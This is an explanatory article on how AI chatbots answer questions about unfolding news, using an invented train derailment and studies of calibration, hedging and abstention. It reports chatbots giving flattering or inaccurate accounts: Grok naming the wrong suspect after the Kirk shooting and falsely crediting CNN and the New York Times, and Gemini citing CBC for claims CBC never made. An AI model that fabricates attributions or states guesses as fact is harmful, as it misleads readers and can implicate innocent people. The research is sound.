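# How AI Answers About Unresolved Events Lead Readers to Premature Conclusions

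## Unresolved events and premature conclusions

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini what happened in the news, who did it and why. Some of those questions have no answer yet. Investigators may still be at the scene, and early reports may contradict one another. Even so, a chatbot can produce a fluent explanation within seconds, and its reader can come away believing something that nobody has shown to be true. Computer scientists study whether how sure a chatbot sounds matches how often it is right. Psychologists study how readers respond, and they were testing reactions to lists of causes, innuendo and retracted news long before chatbots existed.

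An *unresolved event* is one where nobody has yet established a fact that people ask about, such as the cause, culprit or motive. The running example is an invented case in which a passenger train derailed two hours ago. Emergency services have confirmed injuries, but the cause is unknown, and a rumour is spreading on social media that somebody sabotaged the track.

This event is only partly unresolved, because it has been established whether anyone was hurt but not why the train derailed. If there was a saboteur, that person's private knowledge of the cause does not make it an established fact. But if the police have already found the cause and are keeping it quiet, the event counts as resolved, even though a web search won't turn up the answer. Most breaking news is unresolved for a time. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes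 breaking news coverage as reporting that "begins incomplete and evolves as new facts surface".

### Two kinds of ignorance

A chatbot may be unable to explain the derailment either because its language model, the program that writes the text, lacks a fact that other people know, or because nobody knows that fact yet.

A model often lacks facts that people already know, because it learns from text collected up to a certain date, and the train derailed after that date. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a chatbot searches for documents and passes them to the model. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues put 2,100 questions to six commercial chatbots, drawing each question from a BBC News article of the same day and offering five possible answers. In a further test with web search switched off, accuracy was 51% to 61%, compared with 89% to 97% with search. Blind guessing would score 20%.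 So search supplies most of the facts a model lacks when a news article contains them. But every question in the study was based on such an article, so the scores don't measure how the same chatbots respond when no article contains the answer, as with the cause of the derailment.

Test collections for language models already separate the two cases. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. It labels questions about events after the model's training "Stale" and questions without a commonly agreed answer "Answer Unknown". "Why did the train derail?" fits both labels. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023)

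presents an earlier collection and uses the phrase "known unknowns" for questions that people understand but cannot settle, such as whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that the leading models of the time, most of them from 2024, coped well with questions whose answers are unknown and struggled with the other types. This is less reassuring for news, because a model can learn from its training text that nobody knows whether we are alone in the universe, but that text contains nothing about a train that derailed two hours ago. Somebody will also probably work out what caused the derailment, so "nobody knows" is a correct reply today but may be wrong next month.

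A chatbot may report that a question has no known answer when it has only failed to find one. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three small commercial models logic puzzles whose answers were all either true or false. When "Unknown" was added as an option, the models chose it about a third of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. When the option was removed, they solved around 66% of the puzzles they had just declined. Yet when asked whether the cause was their own ability or an unanswerable puzzle, the models chose the unanswerable puzzle in 94.6% to 100% of cases. The choice between two explanations was crude, and logic puzzles are very different from news. Still, the result is a reason to look for outside support, such as a statement from investigators that their inquiry continues,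 before accepting a chatbot's answer that nobody knows.

### What makes a conclusion premature

A *premature conclusion* is a belief that someone holds more firmly than the evidence available at the time supports, even if the belief later proves true.

The last clause can look unfair when the reader's conclusion turns out to be correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evidence two hours after the derailment supports a 10% chance of sabotage, but a reader becomes 80% sure of it after reading a chatbot's answer. Six months later, investigators find that somebody had loosened the rail. The reader was right, so it may be unclear what was wrong with the belief.

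If the same reader faced ten derailments with equally thin evidence, sabotage would explain about one of them, based on the figures above. The reader would be 80% sure of sabotage in all ten and wrong in about nine, and might suspect innocent people in those nine. Nothing available at the two-hour mark would distinguish the sabotage case from the others, so a later finding of sabotage could not justify the reader's earlier belief.

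The mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford made a similar argument in 1877. In his best-known case, excerpted in The Marginalian (2017), a shipowner stifles his doubts about a ship, sends it to sea and causes the deaths of those aboard. Clifford holds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had come home. In another case, closer to the derailment, people accuse others on poor evidence, and later facts confirm the accusations. Clifford says the accusers would still not be innocent; "they would only be not found out".

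Unlike Clifford's argument, the definition used here does not assign blame. Someone who trusts a confident answer from a usually reliable chatbot may have behaved sensibly. Their belief is still premature, because it is measured against the evidence that anyone had about the derailment, and the chatbot's confidence added nothing to that evidence. A reader can reasonably think that sabotage is possible but unlikely, and railway staff may reasonably check the rest of the line because of that possibility. A reader who is certain, two hours in, that the rumour is false has also reached a premature conclusion.

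In practice, nobody can say that the evidence supports exactly a one-in-ten chance. The definition therefore works best for clear cases, such as near-certainty about a cause that no investigator has examined. It is also hard to apply to most experiments on AI answers, which use questions whose answers the researchers already know. If a study scores participants only on whether they reach the right answer, someone who accepts a true answer for no good reason counts as a success. Such studies can show that a certain wording changes belief, but researchers must still infer whether that belief would have been premature during an unfolding event.

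### Three answers to one question

Suppose that the reader types, "Why did the train derail?" One possible reply is a confident list of causes:

> Several factors led to the derailment: a broken rail, excessive speed on the approach to a bend, and sabotage of the track.

Another contains the same list with hedges:

> A broken rail, excessive speed on the approach to a bend or, reportedly, sabotage of the track may have led to the derailment.

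A sorted answer separates what is established from what people claim and what remains unknown:

> Nobody has established yet why the train derailed or whether anyone is to blame. Emergency services have confirmed that it derailed about two hours ago and that passengers were injured. Posts on social media claim that someone sabotaged the track, but neither the police nor the railway has confirmed this.

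A *hedge* is wording that signals uncertainty, such as "may", "reportedly" or "I'm not sure". The linguist George Lakoff wrote the classic account of hedges in 1973. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) recounts his argument that ordinary sentences need not be flatly true or false, and that hedges make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. Experimenters need something easier to count, so in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) checked AI answers for hedging words such as "might", "possibly" and "could", and separately for markers of strong assertion such as "clearly", "proven" and "without a doubt". One of their hedged answers, to a question about the 2016 Summer Olympics, reads "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro, Brazil".

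Statements with neither hedges nor words of emphasis are in *plain tone*, which is how chatbots usually write. The confident list is in plain tone. It doesn't use "clearly" or "without a doubt", but "led to" still presents all three causes as fact.

The hedged list is more accurate, since each of its causes is possible, but the reader cannot tell whether "reportedly" refers to a police statement or an anonymous post. The list also presents the rumour in the same way as two causes that nobody has alleged. Finally, it has no *catch-all*, the entry "some other cause" that completes a list of possible explanations. Psychologists have found that leaving explanations off a list affects how people judge the ones on it.

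Hedges also differ in the kind of ignorance they convey. "I'm not sure why the train derailed" describes only the speaker, so the reader may suppose that someone else is sure, whereas "Nobody has established the cause yet" describes the state of the evidence. The sorted answer opens with the second sentence, and neither list contains anything like it. But the sorted answer is the longest of the three, and it repeats the rumour just as the lists do. It would take experiments to find out whether it leaves readers with better-founded beliefs.

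### Calibration

*Calibration* is how closely a stated level of confidence matches the share of statements made at that level that turn out to be correct. If a chatbot says it is "80% sure" of each of 100 answers and 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 55 are right, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points, and if 95 are right, it is underconfident. The 20 wrong answers in the well-calibrated case are not a defect, because readers who are told "80% sure" should expect about that many.

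A single answer cannot show whether a chatbot is calibrated. A chatbot that says it is "80% sure it was sabotage" and proves right may be well calibrated or just lucky, and only its record over many such statements can show which. For unresolved events, that record builds slowly because nobody can grade the answers until the inquiries finish. Researchers mostly measure calibration on settled questions instead. A good score on those may not carry over to the first hours after an accident, when few documents are available and some of them are wrong.

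A plain tone is harder still to interpret because it gives no figure. The reader of the confident list has to guess how sure the chatbot is from its wording, which is a poor guide. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* cites earlier research in which models often expressed uncertainty, but not in a way that reliably matched their underlying certainty. For news, *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports findings from Columbia's Tow Center that AI answers may sound certain when they are wrong and tentative when they are right.

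### How many people get news from chatbots

Relatively few Americans get news from chatbots, but the number is growing. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,166 US adults in late August 2026. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Only 3% do so often, 65% never do, and 1% name chatbots as their preferred source. *News Platform Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that 63% get news from television at least sometimes.

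The widest international figures come from the *Digital News Report 2026*, for which the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Use is highest in the youngest age group (17%) and lowest in the oldest (5%), and 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news. The trade publication Press Gazette notes that the same report found no rise in the United Kingdom or the United States. Pew asked a different question, which may explain why its American figures seem at odds with this finding. Someone who consults a chatbot about the news once a month could answer "sometimes" to Pew and still not count as a weekly user.

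The ways people use chatbots for news make "why" questions likely. The Reuters Institute found that the most common use among these people is asking follow-up questions (42%), and that 35% value the sense that they can get an answer to any question. That sense is a hazard when an event is unresolved. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots come across information they think is inaccurate at least sometimes. But users need something to check an answer against to spot an error, and they have very little two hours after a derailment.

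Few people go straight to a chatbot when news breaks. *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports a Pew survey from December 2025 in which 1% of US adults said they turn first to a chatbot for more information, while 36% go to a preferred news organisation and 28% to a search engine. Among adults under 30, 41% turn first to a search engine. Search can also lead to AI-written text, and *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults now come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. However, the Reuters Institute notes that Google turns off its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for some news queries, especially on breaking or developing stories, and shows original reporting instead. The summaries remain available for searches about the background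 to the news. Someone who looks up the derailment may therefore see only news reports, while someone who searches for how saboteurs derail trains may get an AI summary.

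## How a chatbot builds an answer while the facts are incomplete

When someone asks a chatbot with web search why a train derailed, the language model either answers from what it learned in training or writes a search query. If it searches, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the chatbot's software passes text from some of them to the model. The model then combines that text into a few paragraphs, usually with links.

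The chatbot builds its answer from published pages, and nobody calls the railway to check them. Two hours after the derailment, those pages might include a short statement from the emergency services, a news agency report with an injury count that has since risen, and a few hundred posts about sabotage. A good reporter would know which of these was the most recent and which came from a named person. A chatbot can lose that information at any step, and the reader sees only the finished answer.

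### When no search runs

When someone asks why a train has just derailed, a model that answers without searching has only text written before the accident. It can still produce a convincing reply, because that text covers why trains derail in general. A list of the usual causes then reads like an explanation of this accident.

Such guesses are right often enough to be misleading. The models in the no-search test by Suzgun and colleagues easily beat blind guessing, partly because many questions were about new developments in familiar stories, which a model can sometimes infer. Without search, accuracy fell by 31 percentage points for GPT-5 and by 46 points for Grok 4, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had answered nearly all the same questions correctly with search, so a user who had come to trust it would have had no reason to expect the drop.

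Chatbots can also give outdated facts. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC and coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. When they asked who the pope was, some answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis, who had died in April. Gemini's answer had no links, which is consistent with a reply based on training data alone. Copilot's answer cited Wikipedia and gave the date of Francis's death but still called him the current pope, so searching doesn't always prevent this error.

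A model may treat a true report as the user's mistake. Two NASA astronauts spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. When a user later asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been and suggested that the user was thinking of a science fiction film.

Companies can use a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, to tell the model how to handle events after its training. Suzgun and colleagues compared the two system prompts that they could quote from public sources. Anthropic gave Claude a date when its knowledge ends and told it to explain that it often cannot know about later events. The instructions that xAI published for Grok in November 2025 included the line "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff". That may describe a chatbot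 that searches, but not the underlying model, because the training data for the version of Grok in the study ended in November 2024. The comparison cannot show whether either instruction affects the answers, since the products differ in many other ways.

### What the question takes for granted

Someone who has seen the rumour might ask, "Who sabotaged the train?" The question assumes that someone did. If that is untrue, the question contains a *false premise*, which chatbots often accept without comment.

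Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of a set of real news questions and gave 100 of the altered questions to each of four chatbots. One question asked what share of a policy programme the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation", but the BBC article had credited the figure to a different organisation. Each question included a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", and the researchers measured accuracy by how often a chatbot abstained.

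On unaltered questions, the four chatbots scored between 88% and 96%. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro about 55% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46%. GPT-5 scored 19%, barely better than random guessing among six options, and accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

Flagging a false premise did not guarantee a good answer. Claude flagged 78% of the false premises but often still chose a wrong option, while Grok flagged only 59% and had the highest score. Even a poor answer gives readers some warning if it raises doubt about whether anyone sabotaged the train.

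According to the researchers, the models took the user's version of events as given and then looked for material to fit it. If so, the wording of a question affects the search as well as the answer. A search for "train saboteur" will mostly find pages that mention a saboteur, and after two hours most of those will repeat the rumour.

The researchers designed the questions to mislead and tested them only in English over four days, so these scores don't measure how often chatbots fail on ordinary people's questions. Also, every altered detail was false, and published reporting could have exposed it. Nobody has yet established whether the sabotage happened, so a search may find nothing that contradicts a claim that it did. The test doesn't cover this kind of case, which looks harder.

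### Finding and choosing sources

Even when the question is sound, the search may return the wrong pages. With search on, the six chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested averaged 88.1% accuracy across all 2,100 BBC questions. Gemini 3 Flash did best at 95.6%, GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, came last at 69.0%. Search problems accounted for more than 70% of the errors. When a chatbot found a suitable page, it nearly always extracted the right answer.

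The researchers used three language models to sort the 1,497 errors into eight types. All three agreed in only 54.5% of cases, so the shares below are approximate. The last column gives invented examples based on the derailment.

| Type of error | Share of errors | How it might look after the derailment |
|---|---|---|
| Search finds nothing relevant | 38.8% | The chatbot misses the railway's statement |
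| Search finds a related page with different details | 32.7% | The answer describes an earlier derailment on the same line |
| Answer is in the wrong format | 9.2% | No equivalent, since this concerns the test format |
| Model's own reasoning overrides the evidence | 8.2% | The answer blames speed, although the railway has reported a normal speed |
| Fact goes to the wrong person or organisation | 4.5% | A passenger's guess appears as a police statement |
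| Model misreads the right page | 3.3% | "No evidence of sabotage so far" becomes "not sabotage" |
| Model confuses times or dates | 1.8% | The first injury count appears as the latest |
| Model drops a qualifying word | 1.5% | "Alleged sabotage" becomes "sabotage" |

The last two types of error could matter much more in breaking news than they appear to in the table. The BBC questions were about settled details such as a place, a figure or a quotation, and most of those have no qualifier like "alleged" that a chatbot could drop. The researchers also think they undercounted confusion about time, because it often occurs within the second type of error.

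Searches failed most often on local details and people few English-language outlets had covered. Accuracy was 79% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and 89% to 91% on the other five. Chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A derailment in a small town usually starts as a local story, so search may work worst in the first hours, when readers have little else to check an answer against.

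Law and business also affect which pages a chatbot uses. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude and GPT-4o mini never cited it and GPT-5 hardly ever did. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, and the researchers suggest that chatbots from companies that respect those restrictions will cite it less. Most of the chatbots could still find the same facts elsewhere, because other outlets had reported them. They may not be able to when only one newsroom has covered a story.

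Some of the available pages are also unreliable. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster in the EBU study, complained that the chatbots presented social media posts and personal blogs alongside established news organisations without indicating that they differed in credibility. In one answer to Radio France, Gemini used a satirical radio segment as evidence about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute.

A page can also be on the right subject but have nothing to do with the event. The Independent reports that the fact-checking charity Full Fact tried Google Lens, an image search tool, after the Huntingdon train stabbings in England, and Google's AI overview linked the attack to a video of a confrontation on a train. The video did not show the attack and was almost certainly AI-generated.

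Chatbots can check facts much better when they have better sources. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, reports an experiment in which models received relevant summaries of articles by the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact. The best combination scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. But this only works if somebody has already checked the claim.

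The BBC test also relied on published answers. None of its five options was "not yet known", so a chatbot could not get credit for recognising an open question. When Suzgun and colleagues asked questions without the options on one day in April 2026, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%, and the graders marked replies such as "I could not find..." as wrong. That is fair when the BBC has published the answer, but the same rule would give no credit to a chatbot that correctly said nobody knew why the train had derailed.

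### Merging reports that disagree

Models often have to handle conflicting reports of the same event. Suzgun and colleagues reproduce a case in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet looked up the budget per episode of a Canadian television series. One source said just under 3 million Canadian dollars, two said less than 5 million, and a student newspaper said about $3.6 million. Claude chose 3.6 million Canadian dollars because it was "the most specific" figure. A BBC article gave the budget as "less than C$5m", with $3.6m as the US dollar equivalent, so Claude had apparently presented a correct US dollar figure as Canadian dollars.

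Specific detail is a poor reason to believe a report in the first hours after an accident. Investigators say little at that stage and tend to be vague, whereas a rumour may include a loosened bolt, an exact time and a culprit's name.

A model may also fill a gap with its own arithmetic. Gemini 3 Pro was asked when a town councillor learned that his wife was safe after a school shooting in British Columbia. It calculated from the length of the lockdown that he must have heard at about 15:30, but according to the BBC he heard nothing until after 17:00. The calculation was sensible, but the time would look just like a reported fact to a reader who wasn't shown how the model got it.

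Chatbots can get a developing story wrong by mixing reports from different dates. In the EBU study, journalists rated 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most frequent problems were with sourcing (31%) and accuracy (20%). Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. Yle's reviewers noted that chatbots "often combine information from articles published at different times". The earthquake had struck about two months before the test. By then the toll was no longer changing quickly, but earlier reports with different tolls were still available.

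Some answers about Myanmar repeated an early US Geological Survey figure of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. The figure came from a forecasting model, which had put the probability of a toll in that range at 35%. Perplexity gave the range and correctly said that officials had not confirmed it, but left out that it was a forecast, so a reader would probably take it for a provisional body count.

A chatbot that combines two reports can also imply a causal link that appears in neither. Copilot mentioned Musk's resignation as a presidential adviser together with the argument about the salute, which misleadingly implied that the salute had led to the resignation. This is an obvious risk with "why" questions. If a railway dismissed a maintenance contractor in the week before the derailment, a chatbot could report both events accurately and still invent a connection between them.

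A chatbot can also treat a source's silence as a denial. When Perplexity found nothing about the salute on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, it answered that, according to GPB, Musk had not given one. The same error in an answer about the derailment would turn "the police have not mentioned sabotage" into "the police say it was not sabotage".

In a later test for Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots still sometimes gave outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. The questions were mostly about rules and public policy, which change much more slowly than the facts about an accident.

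### Putting the answer into words

A chatbot's summary may omit attributions that the retrieved page includes. The EBU journalists found significant problems with separating opinion from fact in 6% of answers. In one, Copilot repeated as fact the White House's account of how Donald Trump had calculated tariffs, although several economists had disputed it. A summary could drop "posts on social media claim that" from the sentence about sabotage in the same way.

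Six percent is fairly low, and in the BBC's part of the study the share fell from 12% in an earlier round to 3%. But the 6% average covers all 30 questions, including simple ones such as where Musk is from, which involve hardly any opinion to confuse with fact. The study does not give a separate figure for events with an unknown cause.

The Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Gemini how the recent Los Angeles fires had started. Gemini replied that investigators had not identified the ignition source of every fire, then explained at length how climate change had made the fires more likely and more severe. It credited this explanation to CBC News, but none of the five sources it listed was from CBC, and CBC's reviewers could trace the statements only to interviews with experts. The conditions that help a fire spread are relevant background, but they don't explain how it started. A reader could easily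 finish the reply without remembering that the causes of some fires were still unknown.

A BBC reviewer similarly complained that another Gemini answer gave an explanation instead of "a simple and accurate 'we don't know'". The chatbots declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes some questions added by individual broadcasters.

Chatbots used to decline to answer questions more often. Researchers collected 300 chatbot replies to 100 questions about the UK general election of July 2024 in the two weeks before the vote. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports that ChatGPT generally answered, while Gemini often did not.

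*Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (beSpacific, 2025) reports on tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. The leading chatbots declined 31% of NewsGuard's prompts about controversial news in August 2024 and none in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts that led them to repeat a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

NewsGuard regards the loss of refusals as a key factor, but it is probably not the only one. If both figures are shares of all prompts, chatbots repeated falsehoods in about 26% of the prompts they answered in 2024 (18 out of 69). For the loss of refusals to explain the whole increase, they would have had to repeat falsehoods in about 55% of the cases they had previously declined. That is possible, since companies may have blocked the riskiest questions. Search may also have contributed. NewsGuard points out that chatbots now draw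 on live web results, which propagandists sometimes plant.

Refusing to answer isn't ideal either, because someone who asks about the derailment doesn't learn that passengers were hurt or that the cause is still unknown. NewsGuard's audit covers claims that NewsGuard had already judged false, so it cannot show how chatbots handle a rumour that might be true. Chatbots rarely say "we don't know", perhaps partly because their training rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

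### The hours after the shooting of Charlie Kirk

On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. Users of the social network X can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Many of Grok's answers about the shooting therefore appeared in public, alongside the rumours users had asked it to check.

Some of the errors were about Kirk's death, which was no longer in doubt. CBS News found a dozen posts from the day after the shooting in which Grok said Kirk was alive. *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, a report by the news agency AFP published in The Star, describes how Grok called a genuine video of the shooting a "meme edit" and added, "No actual harm; he's fine and active as ever". The X account of Perplexity, an AI search engine, stated that nobody had shot Kirk, called the shooting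 a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement about his death was fabricated.

These replies resemble Gemini's answer about the astronauts. A model trained before Kirk's death might well treat news of it as false. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that models produce what is likely rather than what somebody has checked, and could also pick up posts that questioned the death. The chatbots may therefore have failed to search, or searched and found the wrong posts. Neither news report shows what they retrieved, so it is impossible to say which happened. Perplexity said that the account lacked recent improvements to the company's technology, and removed the account from X.

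The killer's identity, by contrast, was still unknown to the public. CBS News identified 10 posts in which Grok named the wrong man before the authorities released the suspect's name. AFP reports that Grok said the man had been identified as the shooter and wrongly attributed this to outlets such as CNN and the New York Times. He was a retiree living in Canada, and thousands of social media posts called him the culprit.

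Grok's false claim that two national news organisations had confirmed the name matters as much as the wrong name itself. Most people know that social media fills with guesses after a shooting and can discount a name from an anonymous account, but they have much less reason to doubt one that national news organisations appear to have confirmed. A reader could have discovered that Grok was repeating a rumour only by searching for the articles and finding none.

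Google's AI Overview made a related mistake late on Thursday evening. Someone searching for the last person to ask Kirk a question would have read that this was the person the FBI was looking for. Genuine reports of the shooting probably mentioned both people, which may be why the summary confused them. The claim was gone by Friday morning. Google told CBS News that its systems might have "misinterpreted web content or missed some context", and that the vast majority of searches on the subject returned accurate answers.

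Grok also said that reports of Kirk's death "remain conflicting" after officials had confirmed it. It should have shown that caution about the killer's identity, where it had been far too definite.

After Utah's governor named the suspect on Friday, Grok gave contradictory answers about the suspect's politics. One post called him a registered Republican, and others called him a nonpartisan voter. Voter records showed no party affiliation. Many of the people asking presumably wanted a clue to the motive, and the Republican label could have misled them about it.

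Chatbot output can also become a source for later answers. Grok produced "enhanced" versions of photographs the FBI had released, and a county sheriff's office in Utah reposted one, then warned that AI appeared to have distorted the face and clothing. For a while, people looking for official pictures of the suspect could have found an altered image on an official account.

Grok eventually posted that it had named the wrong man. By then his name and face were circulating on X, and a first report can keep influencing people after a correction. CBS News documented these errors but does not say how many of Grok's posts about the shooting it examined, so its figures can't be used to estimate how common the errors were.

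### Before and after a fact check

In an analysis from August 2026, Full Fact (2026) tested whether a chatbot's answers improve once somebody has published the facts. Its journalists asked chatbots about fake images, mislabelled videos and false claims circulating online, both before and after Full Fact had written about them.

The chatbots' answers often seem to have improved after the fact checks were published. The list of errors after publication has six entries, and the earlier list is much longer. Before publication, ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini all said that an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission was real. Only the two Gemini models appear in the later list for that image. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash had also accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant, and afterwards only Grok still did. A chatbot's absence from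 the later list suggests that it had stopped making the mistake, though the fact check may not have been the reason.

Other errors persisted. Grok continued to describe an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake with genuine but falsely captioned film of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, which it described as AI-generated both before and after publication.

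The questions from before publication are closer to an unresolved event than those in the BBC or NewsGuard tests, because in some cases nobody may yet have established where the picture came from. But evidence was usually available, such as an older copy of the same video. Full Fact's list is also mostly claims that turned out to be false, so a chatbot that doubted everything would have avoided most of the errors on it. A chatbot could not find the cause of the derailment on another website, or work it out by doubting every explanation.

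Evidence from war coverage also suggests that chatbots do better when they can use other people's fact checks. NPR's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* describes research in which Grok's answers became more consistent when it referred to Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact checks on X, although it still contradicted itself. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated images from the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, and at other times answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers. After the derailment, a chatbot would have no fact check about the cause to cite until investigators had examined the track.

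## Why the stated certainty runs ahead of the evidence

A chatbot can retrieve the right pages about the derailment and still describe the cause with more certainty than any of them. It can do this by stating an uncertain guess confidently or by leaving out who made a claim. Researchers have measured both problems, but mostly on questions with known answers.

### Comparing a model's words with its confidence

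Researchers often estimate a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, built a score on this idea. They split an answer into separate assertions and give each one two numbers between 0 and 1. *Decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would put on the assertion after seeing only the wording. *Confidence* is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict it. The score for the whole answer is:

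> faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

The average covers every assertion in the answer. The vertical bars denote the absolute value of each gap, so a needless hedge raises the average as much as a missing hedge with the same size gap.

Suppose researchers ask a model why a train derailed, and it answers that someone sabotaged the track. They then ask the same question 20 more times. Six of the new answers also give sabotage as the cause and 14 give other causes, so the model's confidence in sabotage is 0.3. If the first answer was worded "Someone sabotaged the track", its decisiveness is about 1, which is 0.7 higher than the confidence, so its faithfulness is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If it was worded "It may have been sabotage", and readers take that to mean a 40% chance, the difference is 0.1 and its faithfulness is 0.9.

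To compare models fairly, Yona and colleagues give equal weight to each level of confidence from 0 to 1. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence in that answer, and those confidences average 0.5. Without instructions about uncertainty, the five GPT and Gemini models in the study never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57.

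*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 16 models and ten sets of questions, on subjects from general knowledge to mathematics. Without special instructions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and many answers sounded almost completely certain even when repeated answers disagreed. Telling the models to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62 when the best of several instructions was used for each set of questions. The exact wording of the instruction made little difference.

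Even 0.62 is a poor score, because a model that conveyed 50% confidence in every sentence would score 0.75 by the same formula without distinguishing facts from guesses. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is more revealing. For 14 of the 16 models, it was between −0.22 and 0.23 across the sets of questions, which is close to zero.

Liu and colleagues tried three methods that developers use to make a model's confidence match its accuracy. None fixed the wording, and two made it much worse, cutting scores from above 0.5 to between 0.10 and 0.29. Longer instructions that prompt a model to reflect on its own confidence worked better, improving scores by up to 61%. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple instruction 83% of the time.

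The faithfulness score has a weakness that matters for news, because repeated answers can agree when the model makes the same mistake every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, checked this with 99 trivia questions and three extra answers to each. All three extra answers repeated the error in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

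After the derailment, a chatbot whose searches keep returning the same rumour might blame sabotage 20 times out of 20. "Someone sabotaged the track" would then earn a perfect faithfulness score of 1, although nobody has any evidence for it. The score compares how certain a model sounds with how consistent its answers are, so it cannot be used to detect answers that go beyond the evidence.

### How consistently models use hedges

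A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, so that a regular user could learn what it signals. In May 2026, Liu and Cohan tested this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They gave 11 sets of questions to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and told them to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences containing it.

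These averages predicted confidence fairly well on similar questions and less well on different ones. If GPT-5's confidence averages 70% when it writes "probably" in answers to one set of questions, its confidence in a new "probably" sentence would typically differ from 70% by about 11 percentage points on questions from the same set and about 26 points on questions from another. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the differences were smaller, at 8 and 12 points.

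But Gemini's hedges were also nearly interchangeable. The average confidence behind them differed little from one hedge to the next, with a standard deviation of 8% of the mean. Larger models generally used hedges more consistently than smaller ones, but their hedges were no more distinct from one another.

Most models' expressions ranked in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, in large part because Liu and Cohan had included sentences with no hedge in the ranking. When they took those sentences out, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B.

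A hedge in a model's answer tells the reader something, but the choice of hedging word adds little. Someone who reads that the train "possibly" hit an obstacle and "probably" had a broken rail should not assume that the model has more support for the second cause. The study used standard question sets rather than live news searches, where "reportedly" may come from the retrieved article.

### When a model should hold back

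Sometimes a model should not give a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it avoids answering definitively, whether by admitting ignorance, adding caveats or answering only part of the question. The sorted answer about the derailment would count as an abstention because it reports the injuries but does not name a cause.

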